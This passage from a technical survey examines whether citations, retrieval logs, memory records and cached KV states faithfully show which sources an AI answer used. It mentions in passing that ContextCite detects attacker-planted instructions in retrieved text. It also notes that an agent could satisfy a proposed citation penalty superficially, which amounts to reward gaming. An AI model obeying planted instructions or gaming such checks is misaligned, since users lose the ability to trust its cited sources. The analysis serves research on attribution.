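| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model is statistically significant, and in that case (R-Search on RAGTruth) the agent did worse. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three. A lack of improvement would not be surprising, because an agent that finds the right answer but attaches the wrong citation number still gets the full reward.

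However, the models did not answer the same questions. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the base model, and the questions it skipped may have been unusually hard to cite sources for. These agents normally search several times before answering, so the results may not apply to their ordinary use.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest building the planting test into training by penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would probably lower the rate of such citations, but the agent could achieve that by learning to avoid passages that end in a stray fragment, because the planted words always went at the end. Its ordinary citations might be no more faithful than before.

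### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan describe the moved citations as unfaithful, and their paper opens with the problem of systems that cite a source they did not use. But the test does not show that the model didn't use the passage it originally cited. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times, then chosen a citation number by looking for a passage that shares words with its sentence. In that case, the first citation would correctly identify the answer's source, and the citation would still move to the cartoon after the planting.

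The opposite error is also possible. A model might know the name from training, ignore all five passages and cite the article because it shares the most words with the answer. If the four extra words in the cartoon summary are not enough to outweigh this overlap, the citation does not change, and the test counts it as a success. The share of citations that point to unused passages could therefore be higher or lower than 14 per cent. The test instead measures how easily matching words change which passage the model cites. If they change it often, a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

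Khan and Bhuyan also raise an objection to calling the moved citations unfaithful. The prompt tells the model to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so the model may be following the prompt when it cites that passage. This objection is unconvincing in the cartoon example, because "Heath Ledger plays the" leaves out his role, but in other cases four words may contain the whole fact. The researchers did not check by hand how often that happens.

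Changing what a passage states tests more directly whether it matters. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, selected questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, could answer without any passage. They then added either a passage that agreed with the model's answer or a slightly edited one that supported a different answer. For example, an edited text about France might name Rome as the capital. With the agreeing passage, the model gave its usual answer to 119 of 120 questions. With the edited one, it gave the passage's answer to 75 questions, kept its own answer on 37 and said something else on 8.

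The result depends heavily on what is in the prompt. On 113 of these questions, scrambling the word order of the edited passage cut the share of answers that followed it from 64 to 32 per cent. When the prompt contained evidence for both answers, only 7 per cent followed the edited passage. On another dataset, the same model followed the conflicting passage 94 per cent of the time.

This test can show that a model is able to use a passage, but not whether it did so in the original run. A model that switches to "Rome" when the passage says so may still have answered "Paris" from memory when the passage said "Paris". Yu and colleagues make this point themselves.

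### Removing random subsets of passages

Another approach leaves the wording of the passages alone and removes some of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use such removals to find the sources that influenced an answer. Their method, one of those that Qian and colleagues compared with their own, starts from an answer R that the model has already given:

1. Divide the retrieved text into d sources, usually sentences.
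2. Keep or remove each source at random with equal probability. Write the choice as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
3. Compute the probability p(v) that the model would give the answer R with only the kept sources in the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model, in which the weight w_i is the score of source i:

ln[p(v) / (1 − p(v))] ≈ b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + … + w_dv_d

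The left side, the logit, maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. Having so few nonzero weights is reasonable because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

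Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs did as well as or better than four alternatives, including attention weights. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, which fits the doubts from 2019 about relying on attention. When an attacker had planted hidden instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

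A high score means that the source influenced the answer, whether or not it supports the answer. If a model makes a false statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, and a reader can then spot the mistake. But a sentence that fully supports the answer gets a low score if the model would have given the same answer without it. The shop's policy might score close to zero for this reason, in which case "[1]" would fail Wallat and colleagues' third condition.

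The scores can mislead in other ways. A model might write, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test, so the source with the birth date may get no credit for the second sentence. Removing a source sentence can also change the meaning of the next one if the next one begins with "he". The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer, so a shop is unlikely to run it on every reply.

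Later methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates the effect of removing each source, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, although the smaller the model, the less its results resemble the original's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a single predictor on the results of many removals, using the model's attention weights as input. Analysing a new answer then takes little computation because it doesn't require fitting a new linear model. Using attention weights to predict the effect of an intervention is more modest than reading them directly as an explanation.

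### When two passages state the same fact

In the shop's log, passages 1 and 2 both say that customers can cancel before shipping. Suppose an engineer runs the model with every combination of the two and measures the probability of the original answer. The probabilities here are invented. The last column comes from a linear model of the kind ContextCite uses, fitted to the four rows without the Lasso penalty:

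| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 2 only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, but the answer becomes unlikely when both are removed, as the last row shows. An engineer who tests one passage at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters and that the model answered from memory.

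The linear model gives each passage a weight of 2.02, half the difference between the logits for 0.95 and 0.25, because some of its runs lack both passages. But it predicts that removing one passage would lower the probability to 0.87, and it underestimates the effect of removing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their effects.

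The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to share out credit. A passage's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the result, averaged over all possible orders of adding the passages one at a time. Whichever of the shop's two passages comes first gets all the credit, so on average each gets half, again 2.02. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values for retrieved documents. It notes that calculating them exactly is feasible only for a small number of documents, and that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

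The example also shows a problem with defining influence to mean that the output would have differed without the item. By that definition, neither passage influenced the answer, although the two together did. The model may have relied only on passage 1 and used passage 2 only when passage 1 was missing, or it may have drawn on both. The four probabilities could be the same in either case, so no combination of removals can determine whether "[1]" names the passage the model used.

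The same necessary fact often appears in more than one candidate source. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two benchmarks of questions about documents with text, tables and charts. One benchmark provides 15 candidate passages and images with each question, and in 52 per cent of its questions at least one necessary fact appeared in two or more of them. A language model made the annotations, and two people who checked a sample found that most of its errors were repetitions it had missed.

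Yuan and colleagues then covered the relevant text on the page with grey boxes (or replaced it with a placeholder for the model that reads only text). They first covered only the location that the benchmark lists as the source, then every location where they had found the fact. The table includes only questions that a model had answered correctly with nothing covered and for which the prompt contained at least one copy of the fact:

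| Model | Questions | Still correct, listed source covered | Still correct, all copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of these questions, covering the listed source did not change the answer, but covering all the copies did. Testing one passage at a time would have missed the dependence in each of these cases. The samples are small. The true share may be higher, because some answers stayed the same after all the copies were covered only because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

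The researchers also ran ContextCite with the text-only model. When the fact had no copy, the block of text containing it ranked between second and third on average. When there was a copy, ContextCite divided the credit, as in the shop example. The block from the listed source fell to 13th and got about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally does.

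An engineer can avoid the worst mistake by finding all the passages that state a fact and removing them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it and check each one. Removing the passages it found closed 78 per cent of the gap between covering one location and covering every known one, but the search still missed many copies. A simpler rule removed every block containing the key words or numbers. It caught more copies, but it covered three times the area and changed more answers that should have stayed the same.

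### How a model decides to write a citation

A removal test can measure a passage's effect on an answer, but it does not show how the model picks the citation number in brackets. To study this, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which values produce an effect. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite the document only if it contained relevant information.

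One prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. A second prompt asked the same question with an irrelevant document of similar form. Both included the start of the answer. After the word "Kampala", the model tends to open a citation bracket in the first run and to end the sentence with a full stop in the second. The researchers measured D, the model's raw score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop, and then copied one internal value at a time from the first run into the second:

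effect = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

If D is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after the patch, the copied value restores a quarter of the difference.

No single component controls whether the model adds a citation. In the earliest layer, the name "Uganda" in the document affects the internal values at the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but replacing the values at this one position can switch the citation on or off. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as a sign that the model marks the name as already seen in the document.

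Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute, and certain attention heads among them, such as head 8 in layer 15, seem to be necessary. Giving that head its values from the irrelevant run removes more than 60 per cent of the tendency to cite. But giving any one such head its values from the relevant run during the irrelevant run recovers only 10 to 30 per cent, which suggests that several conditions have to hold at once. Later components, including head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

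The researchers tested whether these components control citations by strengthening or weakening the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 produced over 90 per cent of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of another set of components by 0.6 removed nine of 13 unwanted citations. Across the whole dataset, strengthening the components also produced slightly more unwanted citations, so it makes the model more likely to cite in general rather than better at judging when to cite.

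The repair carried over only weakly to harder questions. On 6,808 questions that require several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow matching of names. This would help explain why four planted words can move a citation, although that test used a different model. The evidence for their conclusion is incomplete, because the relevant document both named Uganda and contained the answer, while the irrelevant one did neither. A document that says only that Uganda lies in East Africa would separate the two factors. If the model cited that document when asked for the capital, name matching would be a much more convincing explanation.

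They also suggest that the model may decide to cite in parallel with producing the answer. As evidence, they report that the internal values at the answer word were not among the most decisive, though elsewhere they describe this position as the place where earlier signals come together. They studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time, and their patching located components without tracing the connections between them. They also did not map how the model arrives at "Kampala", so how much the two processes share is not yet known.

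## Models built so that the recorded memory affects the output

Van Dort and Heuss had to search a finished model for the parts that produce a citation. Other researchers have built models in which retrieved information enters the prediction by a known route. In the simplest of these, an engineer can calculate the memory's effect on a predicted word directly from the log.

### A memory with a fixed share of the prediction

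*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. It combines a trained language model with a datastore, a table with one row for every token in a collection of text. Each row contains the token and a vector f(c), which the model computes from the text c that precedes the token. For a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the table has 103 million rows. Building the table does not change the model's weights.

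To predict the next token y after a text x, the system works as follows:

1. The model computes the vector f(x) and its own probability p_LM(y) for every possible token.
2. A search finds the 1,024 rows whose vectors are closest to f(x).
3. Each of these rows gets a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is its squared distance from f(x). The weights add up to 1, and p_kNN(y) is the total weight of the rows that contain y.
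4. The system mixes the two distributions:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

λ is the weight given to the memory, and it is the same for every prediction. The best value was 0.25 on the Wikipedia articles, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia used a datastore of books to predict text from books.

Here is an invented example with λ = 0.25. The model spreads its remaining probability of 0.7 thinly over many other words.

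| Next word | Memory | Model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.275 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 · 0.2 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.20 |

Without the memory, the model would have output Lyon instead of Paris. The memory contributed 0.20 of the 0.275 for Paris, or 73 per cent.

An engineer can also calculate the effect of individual rows. Suppose two rows for Paris have a weight of 0.4 each, one row for Lyon has 0.2, and the search doesn't replace deleted rows. Without one of the Paris rows, the remaining weights rescale to 0.67 and 0.33, and Paris is still more probable, at 0.242 to Lyon's 0.233. Without both, Lyon is more probable, at 0.40 to 0.075. Unlike removing passages from a prompt, this calculation needs only the logged distances and the model's probabilities, not a new run of the model. It covers only this one word, though. If "Lyon" replaces "Paris",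 the rest of the text may change as well, and finding out how requires a new run.

Khandelwal and colleagues give a real example from an article about the first New Zealand rugby team to tour the British Isles. The text stops after "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model assigned this word a probability of 0.124, and the memory assigned it 0.998, almost all from one training sentence about the team's captain. With λ = 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.34. Other rows in the memory came from sentences that also contained "impact on the", followed by "district" or "game", but their weights were tiny.

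A row can influence a prediction without being evidence for it. Another text describes a singer's operatic debut in 1909, and the missing word is *Carmen*. The row with the most weight comes from a sentence about operas that Mahler brought to a theatre. That sentence is evidence that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, but not that this singer performed in it.

### What the neighbours leave unexplained

The log shows that the captain's sentence was close to the rugby text, but not why. The distance is a sum of differences between two lists of 1,024 numbers, and nobody has established what most of these numbers represent. The distance also depends on where in the network the engineer takes the vector. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect of this choice using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model alone scored 17.96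 on a validation set of articles held back from training. With the memory, it scored 16.06 when the vectors came from a point inside the last layer, but 17.07 when they came from the model's final output.

It is just as unclear how the model arrives at p_LM, which has three quarters of the weight in the example. The datastore can also contain the model's training text. In that case, the captain's sentence may have affected the prediction through both the datastore and the model's weights, but the log records only the effect through the datastore.

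Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, investigated the surprising finding that a memory of text the model has already seen improves its predictions. They replaced a datastore of nearly 150 million rows with a trained table that had one vector for each of 33,000 tokens. The table used the same internal vector as the datastore but retrieved no text. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35 with the table and to 19.10 with the full datastore. A little over half of the gain (55 per cent by their count) therefore came from combining predictions made at two different points in the last layer.

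Two further factors are the approximate search and the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour the closest rows. To save time, the search program approximates the distances and can miss some of the nearest rows. When Xu and colleagues used an exact search instead, perplexity rose from 19.17 to 19.74, possibly because exact neighbours fit the training text too closely. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the datastore helps simply because it memorises the training text. Mixing in a second model that had overfitted this text brought no improvement, which counts against that explanation.

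None of this changes the arithmetic for a single word, and the datastore still contributed 0.25 of the 0.34 for "development". But finding relevant sentences is only part of why the system predicts better, though a reader of the log might take it for the whole reason. The log must also keep the rows and distances that the system used, because an auditor who repeats the search exactly may get different neighbours.

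### When later layers process what the model retrieved

The kNN-LM adds its memory at the very end, when no further computation can change the memory's share. Extended Mind Transformers, which Klett and Ahle (2024), in *Extended Mind Transformers*, propose, retrieve earlier. The model first processes long documents and stores their key and value vectors. When it later answers a question, each token in each layer retrieves the k stored keys most similar to its own query vector. It then attends to them together with the recent text:

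softmax(Q(K_M ⊕ K_L)ᵀ / √d) · (V_M ⊕ V_L)

Q contains the queries, K the keys and V the values. M marks vectors from the memory, L marks those from the recent text, ⊕ joins two lists, and d is the length of a vector.

Klett and Ahle changed facts in Wikipedia articles to check that answers came from the memory and not from training. For example, they replaced the songwriter Lee Hazlewood with Terry Allen in the article on "These Boots Were Made for Walking" and counted only "Terry Allen" as correct. Their models beat the best alternatives on this test by 6 per cent on average, so the stored vectors can determine an answer even when that answer contradicts what the model learned in training.

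A log could record each attention step exactly by keeping every retrieved vector and its attention weight. It would not show how much the memory contributed to the answer, because the result of each step passes through the rest of the layer and then through later layers. Those layers retrieve again, using queries that earlier retrievals have changed. Klett and Ahle found that the method works well only if most layers retrieve.

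There may be no exact share of an output to attribute to the memory. Suppose the memory adds 2 to an internal value, the recent text adds 2, and a later step outputs only the amount above 3. The output is 1. Removing either the memory or the recent text reduces it to 0, so a removal test attributes the whole output to each of them. Klett and Ahle list "causal citations" among the benefits of their design. The retrieved vectors do take part in the computation, but measuring their effect on an answer still requires a removal test.

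The same limit applies to Engram, a memory from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe. Engram stores trained vectors for short sequences of tokens. At certain layers, it works as follows for each position in the text:

1. Hash functions turn the last few tokens into row numbers, and the program joins the vectors in those rows into one vector e.
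2. A gate α between 0 and 1 measures how well e fits the model's internal state h: α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d). Here W_K is a trained matrix, norm rescales a vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "Apple" refers to a fruit, a low gate could suppress a vector about the company.
3. The model multiplies a second projection of e by α, mixes in the results from a few earlier positions and adds the sum to h. The layer's attention step and experts then process the new state.

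The row numbers depend only on the input tokens. Anyone with the text, the tokenizer and the hash functions can recompute them without running the model, so this log is unusually easy to check. The gate depends on the internal state, so the system has to record the gate's value. Different phrases can share a row, so a row number does not identify a single phrase. Cheng and colleagues use several hash functions at once to reduce this ambiguity.

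*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), a study of the hardware for this design, gives layers 2 and 15 of 36 as an example of where Engram could be placed. The memory read at layer 2 then passes through more than 30 further layers.

The test results suggest that Engram does more than help the model recall phrases. Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that had Engram with a model of the same size that lacked it and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They conclude that with the lookups, the early layers no longer have to assemble common phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. If so, a lookup could help produce an answer unrelated to the phrase, and the log of row numbers would not show this.

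### Recording memory reads and program runs

*Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) describes a system with much more extensive records. One part compresses documents into vectors that each cover 64 tokens. Another runs small arithmetic programs step by step. A neural network called the core receives the results of both and writes the answer.

| Part of the system | What it records | What Bochkov claims for the record |
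|---|---|---|
| Document memory | A journal of published, activated and retired versions, and snapshots with checksums | It fixes which documents a run could use. Checksums show that a file is intact, not that it is true. |
| Routing to the core | The type, weight, target position and origin of each item | It helps engineers to locate a failure. |
| Cached readouts | Each block's original tokens, the tokens a decoder recovers from the vector, and the decoder's confidence | It shows how much of the text survived compression. |
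| Program execution | The machine's state before and after every instruction, memory writes and output | Anyone with the program and settings can replay the run. |

The records can mislead. The execution trace can list output that a program tried to write but couldn't because it had reached a limit. The checksum of a result does not cover the machine's settings, so a replay needs a separate record of those. In a check of 2,910 cached blocks, the decoder recovered 75 per cent of the tokens but only one complete block. A log that kept only the document's name would not show these losses.

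The routing records come close to an exact account of one step. If Z is the core's state at some position and z_e is the vector for item e, with weight w_e, the core first computes

R = Σ w_e(z_e − Z) / (ε + Σ w_e)

where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. It then moves Z a fraction of the way along R, so an engineer can calculate how far each item pulled the state. But a trained network immediately corrects the new state, and the core repeats the whole process several times. After that, the items no longer have separate shares.

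Bochkov's experiments show that a correct record of a calculation can accompany a wrong answer. On the arithmetic tests, the system always chose the right operation and computed the right result. But when the core received the result as a single vector, repeated at every position, it wrote the correct number in only 8.6 per cent of cases. Passing the result on in order, token by token, worked better.

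The document memory had a similar problem. In a test with 533,978 questions, the search ranked the right block first about 98 per cent of the time, but none of the core's freely written answers matched the reference exactly. Bochkov also measured the loss, which is lower when the core gives the correct words more probability. The loss was 7.25 with no block, 6.77 with a wrong block and 6.69 with the right one. A wrong block produced 86 per cent of the improvement seen with the right block, which suggests that the core responded mostly to the presence of a block and very little to its content.

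In a smaller experiment, the effect of the content depended on the form in which the core received it:

| Form of the memory | Correct tokens | Rise in loss with the wrong memory | Rise in loss with positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, repeated | 12% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Original tokens, by position | 30% | 3.12 | 2.85 |
| Decoder states, by position | 49% | 5.52 | 4.87 |

A log entry that recorded only a read of the right block would look the same in all three cases, although in the first the content made almost no difference. These tests gave the core help that an ordinary user could not, since the task data often specified where in the source the answer was, and the core received the correct previous tokens when predicting the next one. Most of the figures also come from single experiments. They support Bochkov's claim that detailed records help to locate a failure, in this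 case between the stored information and the text, but they do not explain what the core did with the information.

### A readable library with almost no effect on the answer

A model can also learn to answer without using the part of its memory that people can read. *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (Xun, August 2026) reports such a case. Xun trained small transformers on artificial worlds with known causal rules. The larger version had 126 million parameters and a library of 600 slots. Each slot contained a readable list of causal links, each with a sign showing whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. The slots were divided among six types of evidence. A router sent each piece of evidence to a slot, and an extra reward during training encouraged it to choose one of the right type.

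The library was the only store of causal knowledge that a person could edit, and the rest of the model received information that had passed through it. One would expect a log of the slots to go a long way towards explaining an answer. Xun tested several properties:

- The router did learn to sort evidence by type. Xun measured how much the choice of slot reveals about the type, beyond what chance would produce. The result was 0.10 to 0.13 nats (a unit of information) in three new models, and 0.05 to 0.08 in three models trained without the extra reward.
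- Reversing the sign of a causal link had almost no effect. Xun did this for 150 questions in each of three models, and the numerical answer never changed by more than 0.0000034.
- Retraining a slot's numerical parameters did change the answer to the edited question, with scores of 0.88 to 0.94. On a test of whether the change carried over to other questions, the average was 0.22, below the 0.30 that Xun had set as a pass.
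- Every edit was exactly reversible, in 250 single edits and 1,000 edits from longer sequences per model.

The log of this library would be accurate and tidy, and a reader could easily mistake it for the model's reasoning. If a slot contained "rain lowers the harvest" and the model answered that the harvest would fall, the entry would look like the reason, even though the model would give almost the same answer if someone changed "lowers" to "raises".

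Xun also reports that the sign changes had no side effects, but this means little because they barely affected the answer they were supposed to change. The test altered the contents of slots but not the router's choices, so sending a piece of evidence to a different slot might still change the answer. Xun speculates that training favours using discrete codes as addresses while the ordinary weights compute the answer. All the models share one design, and the experiments used only artificial worlds.

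### A forced path through two recorded states

Xun's model had other ways to reach its answers. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, also from August, removed them. The task is arithmetic with four numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Belay built one model from simple feed-forward networks and another from small transformers, and trained both to produce z₂ and z₃ as well as the answer. The part that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that computes the answer receives only z₃, so no information can bypass the two states.

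The task allows two different paths to the same answer. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), Belay runs the model once normally and once with 8 added to z₂:

| Run | z₂ | z₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Altered | 12 | 13 | 5 |

A record of z₂ can show which path the model took, which the answer alone cannot. Trusted software writes each state into a receipt and adds a code computed with a secret key, so that later changes can be detected. Belay tested whether the states drive the computation by replacing them and comparing the results with those the arithmetic gives. The final model of each design passed all 28,672 of these tests. For this task, the record meets all three requirements for an explanation. It is accurate as long as the software is trustworthy, the recorded states affect what follows, and a reader who knows the three formulas can predict the answer for any other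 input.

Belay also wanted the generated text to carry evidence of the path. After checking the receipt, a separate program writes short reports in which 24 words can vary without changing the meaning, such as "shows" or "reports". Each of the 16 possible values of z₂ makes a different set of words slightly more likely. A detector identifies the value by comparing the words in eight reports with the 16 patterns. Each design passed on all 128 matched pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a test set that Belay sealed before training. A pair passed only if both runs followed the expected path, both receipts were valid and the detector identified both values of z₂.

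The wording adds no proof that the computation took place, because the program inserts the pattern afterwards. Someone who controlled the software and the keys could mark a run that used z₂ = 4 with the pattern for 12. Belay acknowledges that the method depends on trust in the software and keys, and that a signed record stored beside the text would be simpler and stronger where keeping one is possible.

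Belay also tested whether ordinary training produces states that can be recorded in this way. It trained three more transformers with rewards only for the right answer, and all three solved the task perfectly. At 20 places in one of them, it used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a value from a model's internal numbers. The best probe identified z₂ in 23.8 per cent of cases, against about 6 per cent for guessing. For the remainder of z₂ after division by 8, the best result was 45.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. No place met the standard that Belay had set, so the experiment ended.

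The low score for the full value is not surprising, because the answer equals (5a + 5b + 5c + d) mod 8. A model trained only on answers can be correct without distinguishing z₂ = 4 from z₂ = 12, and it can add the four terms without computing z₂. Belay points out that the probes may have missed information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Until someone finds such a form, an engineer who wants to log z₂ in these models will not know which internal numbers to record.

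## What the cached states of a prompt contain

Belay's ordinary transformers solved the arithmetic task, but nobody knew which of their internal numbers a log should keep. A company could avoid this choice by logging every vector in the KV cache. A transformer already needs these vectors to generate an answer, and all the information it uses from earlier tokens passes through them.

### From tokens to cached vectors

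Let h_i be the internal state of token i when it enters a layer. The layer multiplies this state by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q h_i, k_i = W_K h_i, v_i = W_V h_i

It compares the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones, turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values:

α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), o_i = Σ α_ij v_j, for j ≤ i

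Here d is the length of a key. The layer adds a transformed version of o_i to h_i, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer, which computes a new query, key and value from it.

In the first layer, a key or value depends only on the token itself and its position. Suppose a prompt contains the line "status: shipped." The first attention step can move information from "shipped" into the state of the full stop after it, so from the second layer on, the full stop's cached vectors may depend on the status. About 20 layers later, the vectors at a comma hundreds of tokens further on can contain the result of a long computation on everything before it. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so the tokens before "shipped" have the same vectors whatever the status is.

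*Callo* (Ou and Lentz, 2026) measured this effect in coding-agent sessions whose earlier text had changed. It compared the old vectors of unchanged later tokens with freshly computed ones, after correcting for shifts in position. In the first layer, the two agreed to within rounding error. By layers 12 to 14, the median difference was more than twice the rounding error.

Prefill carries out these steps for the whole prompt. During generation, the model computes a query, key and value only for the newest token and compares its query with the cached keys. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) writes the probability of the next token as

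p(x_{t+1} | x_t, C_{1:t−1})

where x_t is the newest token and C_{1:t−1} stands for the cached states of the tokens before it. The earlier text does not appear in this expression. That makes no difference as long as the software computed the cache from exactly that text, but it matters when something changes the text in the middle of a session. According to *PatchKV* (2026), agents make such changes when they replace an outdated tool result, refresh retrieved evidence or shorten their history to a summary. A standard cache can then reuse only the vectors before the change, and the model has to process the rest of the prompt again. This is slow for long prompts, so researchers look for ways to recompute less.

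### A refreshed field that the model ignored

Recomputing only the vectors of the changed words takes the least computation. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026; preprint, June) tested this on decisions that depend on a rule and a changeable field. In one task, the agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". When the status changes to "shipped", the right action changes from cancelling to refusing.

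Li's worked example has the same structure but uses a customer's account role. The role is "verified_admin" at first, which allows the agent to issue the refund the customer requested. If the role changes to "suspended_user", a rule later in the prompt requires the agent to escalate the case instead. The prompt also contains thirty unrelated rules and a list of tools. The role takes up two of the prompt's roughly 958 tokens.

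Li compared four versions of the cache:

| Cache | Vectors of the field | Vectors of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | old value | computed with the old value |
| Field only | new value | computed with the old value |
| Full downstream | new value | recomputed |
| Fresh | new value | from a new prefill of the whole prompt |

The measure is decision recovery, the fraction of the change between the stale and the fresh cache that another cache reproduces. If D is the strength of the model's preference for the action that is right under the new value, then

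recovery = (D_cache − D_stale) / (D_fresh − D_stale)

A recovery of 0 means the model behaves as if nothing had changed, and 1 means it behaves as if it had processed the new prompt from the start.

Refreshing the field alone gave a recovery of −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B and about zero in the Qwen3 models. Recomputing everything after the field gave 1.0, as expected, because the cache is then equivalent to a fresh one. According to Li, refreshing the field recovered so little because the model had already computed what follows from the rule and the role during prefill, and had stored the result in the vectors of later tokens. On this account, the model used the stored result when it selected an action and made almost no use of the vectors at the role itself.

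The role still influenced the action, since a new run with a different role leads to a different action. Li's claim that the field causes less than 1 per cent of the decision applies to the cached vectors of those two tokens, not to the fact they represent.

### Evidence that the model stored a conclusion

Li used activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss applied to citations, to locate the conclusion. The next table shows the recovery after Li copied in vectors from a run with the opposite conclusion. The eight strongest positions are those with the largest effects when Li copied them one at a time. In the example prompt, the strongest positions were mostly punctuation at the end of the rule and tokens in the final instruction.

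| Copied vectors | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field only | about 0 | 0.005 | 0.137 |
| Eight strongest later positions | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Eight random later positions | at most 0.035 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In the first three models, the conclusion seems concentrated in a few positions. In Gemma and Mistral, eight random positions were enough to recover about half of the decision, so the conclusion may be much more widely spread. The different task could explain part of the gap, and each of these two models had only 18 test cases. Li writes that every result holds in the added models, but that overstates the evidence for this one.

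Li also planted a false conclusion by taking the vectors of the later tokens from a run with the opposite conclusion, while leaving the field and its vectors correct. All five models followed the planted vectors, with a recovery between 0.98 and 1.02. This is nearly a mirror image of the field experiment, so it adds little beyond confirming that result.

Later tokens could produce the same results if they held only a copy of the role, not a stored conclusion. To test this, Li kept the role fixed and changed the one word in the rule that names the role requiring escalation, which reverses the right action. Copying only the changed word's vectors had almost no effect (−0.007 to 0.007), but copying the later tokens' vectors carried over the whole reversal (0.998 to 1.009), so the later tokens contained more than the role.

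The timing is evidence against the possibility that the cached states contained just a copy of the changed word, which the model compared with the role only at the end. A linear probe could identify the conclusion on a later token about a third of the way through the layers, whereas the preference at the final token settled about three quarters of the way through.

### Where refreshing the field is enough

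When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, refreshing the field alone gave a recovery of 1.00, compared with 0.00 without reasoning. Each reasoning token can attend to the refreshed field, so the model can reach a new conclusion. In one recorded run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the partial update and 249 with a fresh cache, so the extra reasoning offset some of the computation saved during prefill. Many current models reason by default, so the original result may apply to them mainly when a developer turns reasoning off.

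Refreshing the field also recovered more, 0.25 to 0.63, when the answer was almost a word-for-word copy of the field. In a separate test with stored user memories, it recovered 0.55 in Llama-3.1-70B even without reasoning. The figure of less than 1 per cent therefore applies to fairly small models that have to derive an action from a rule.

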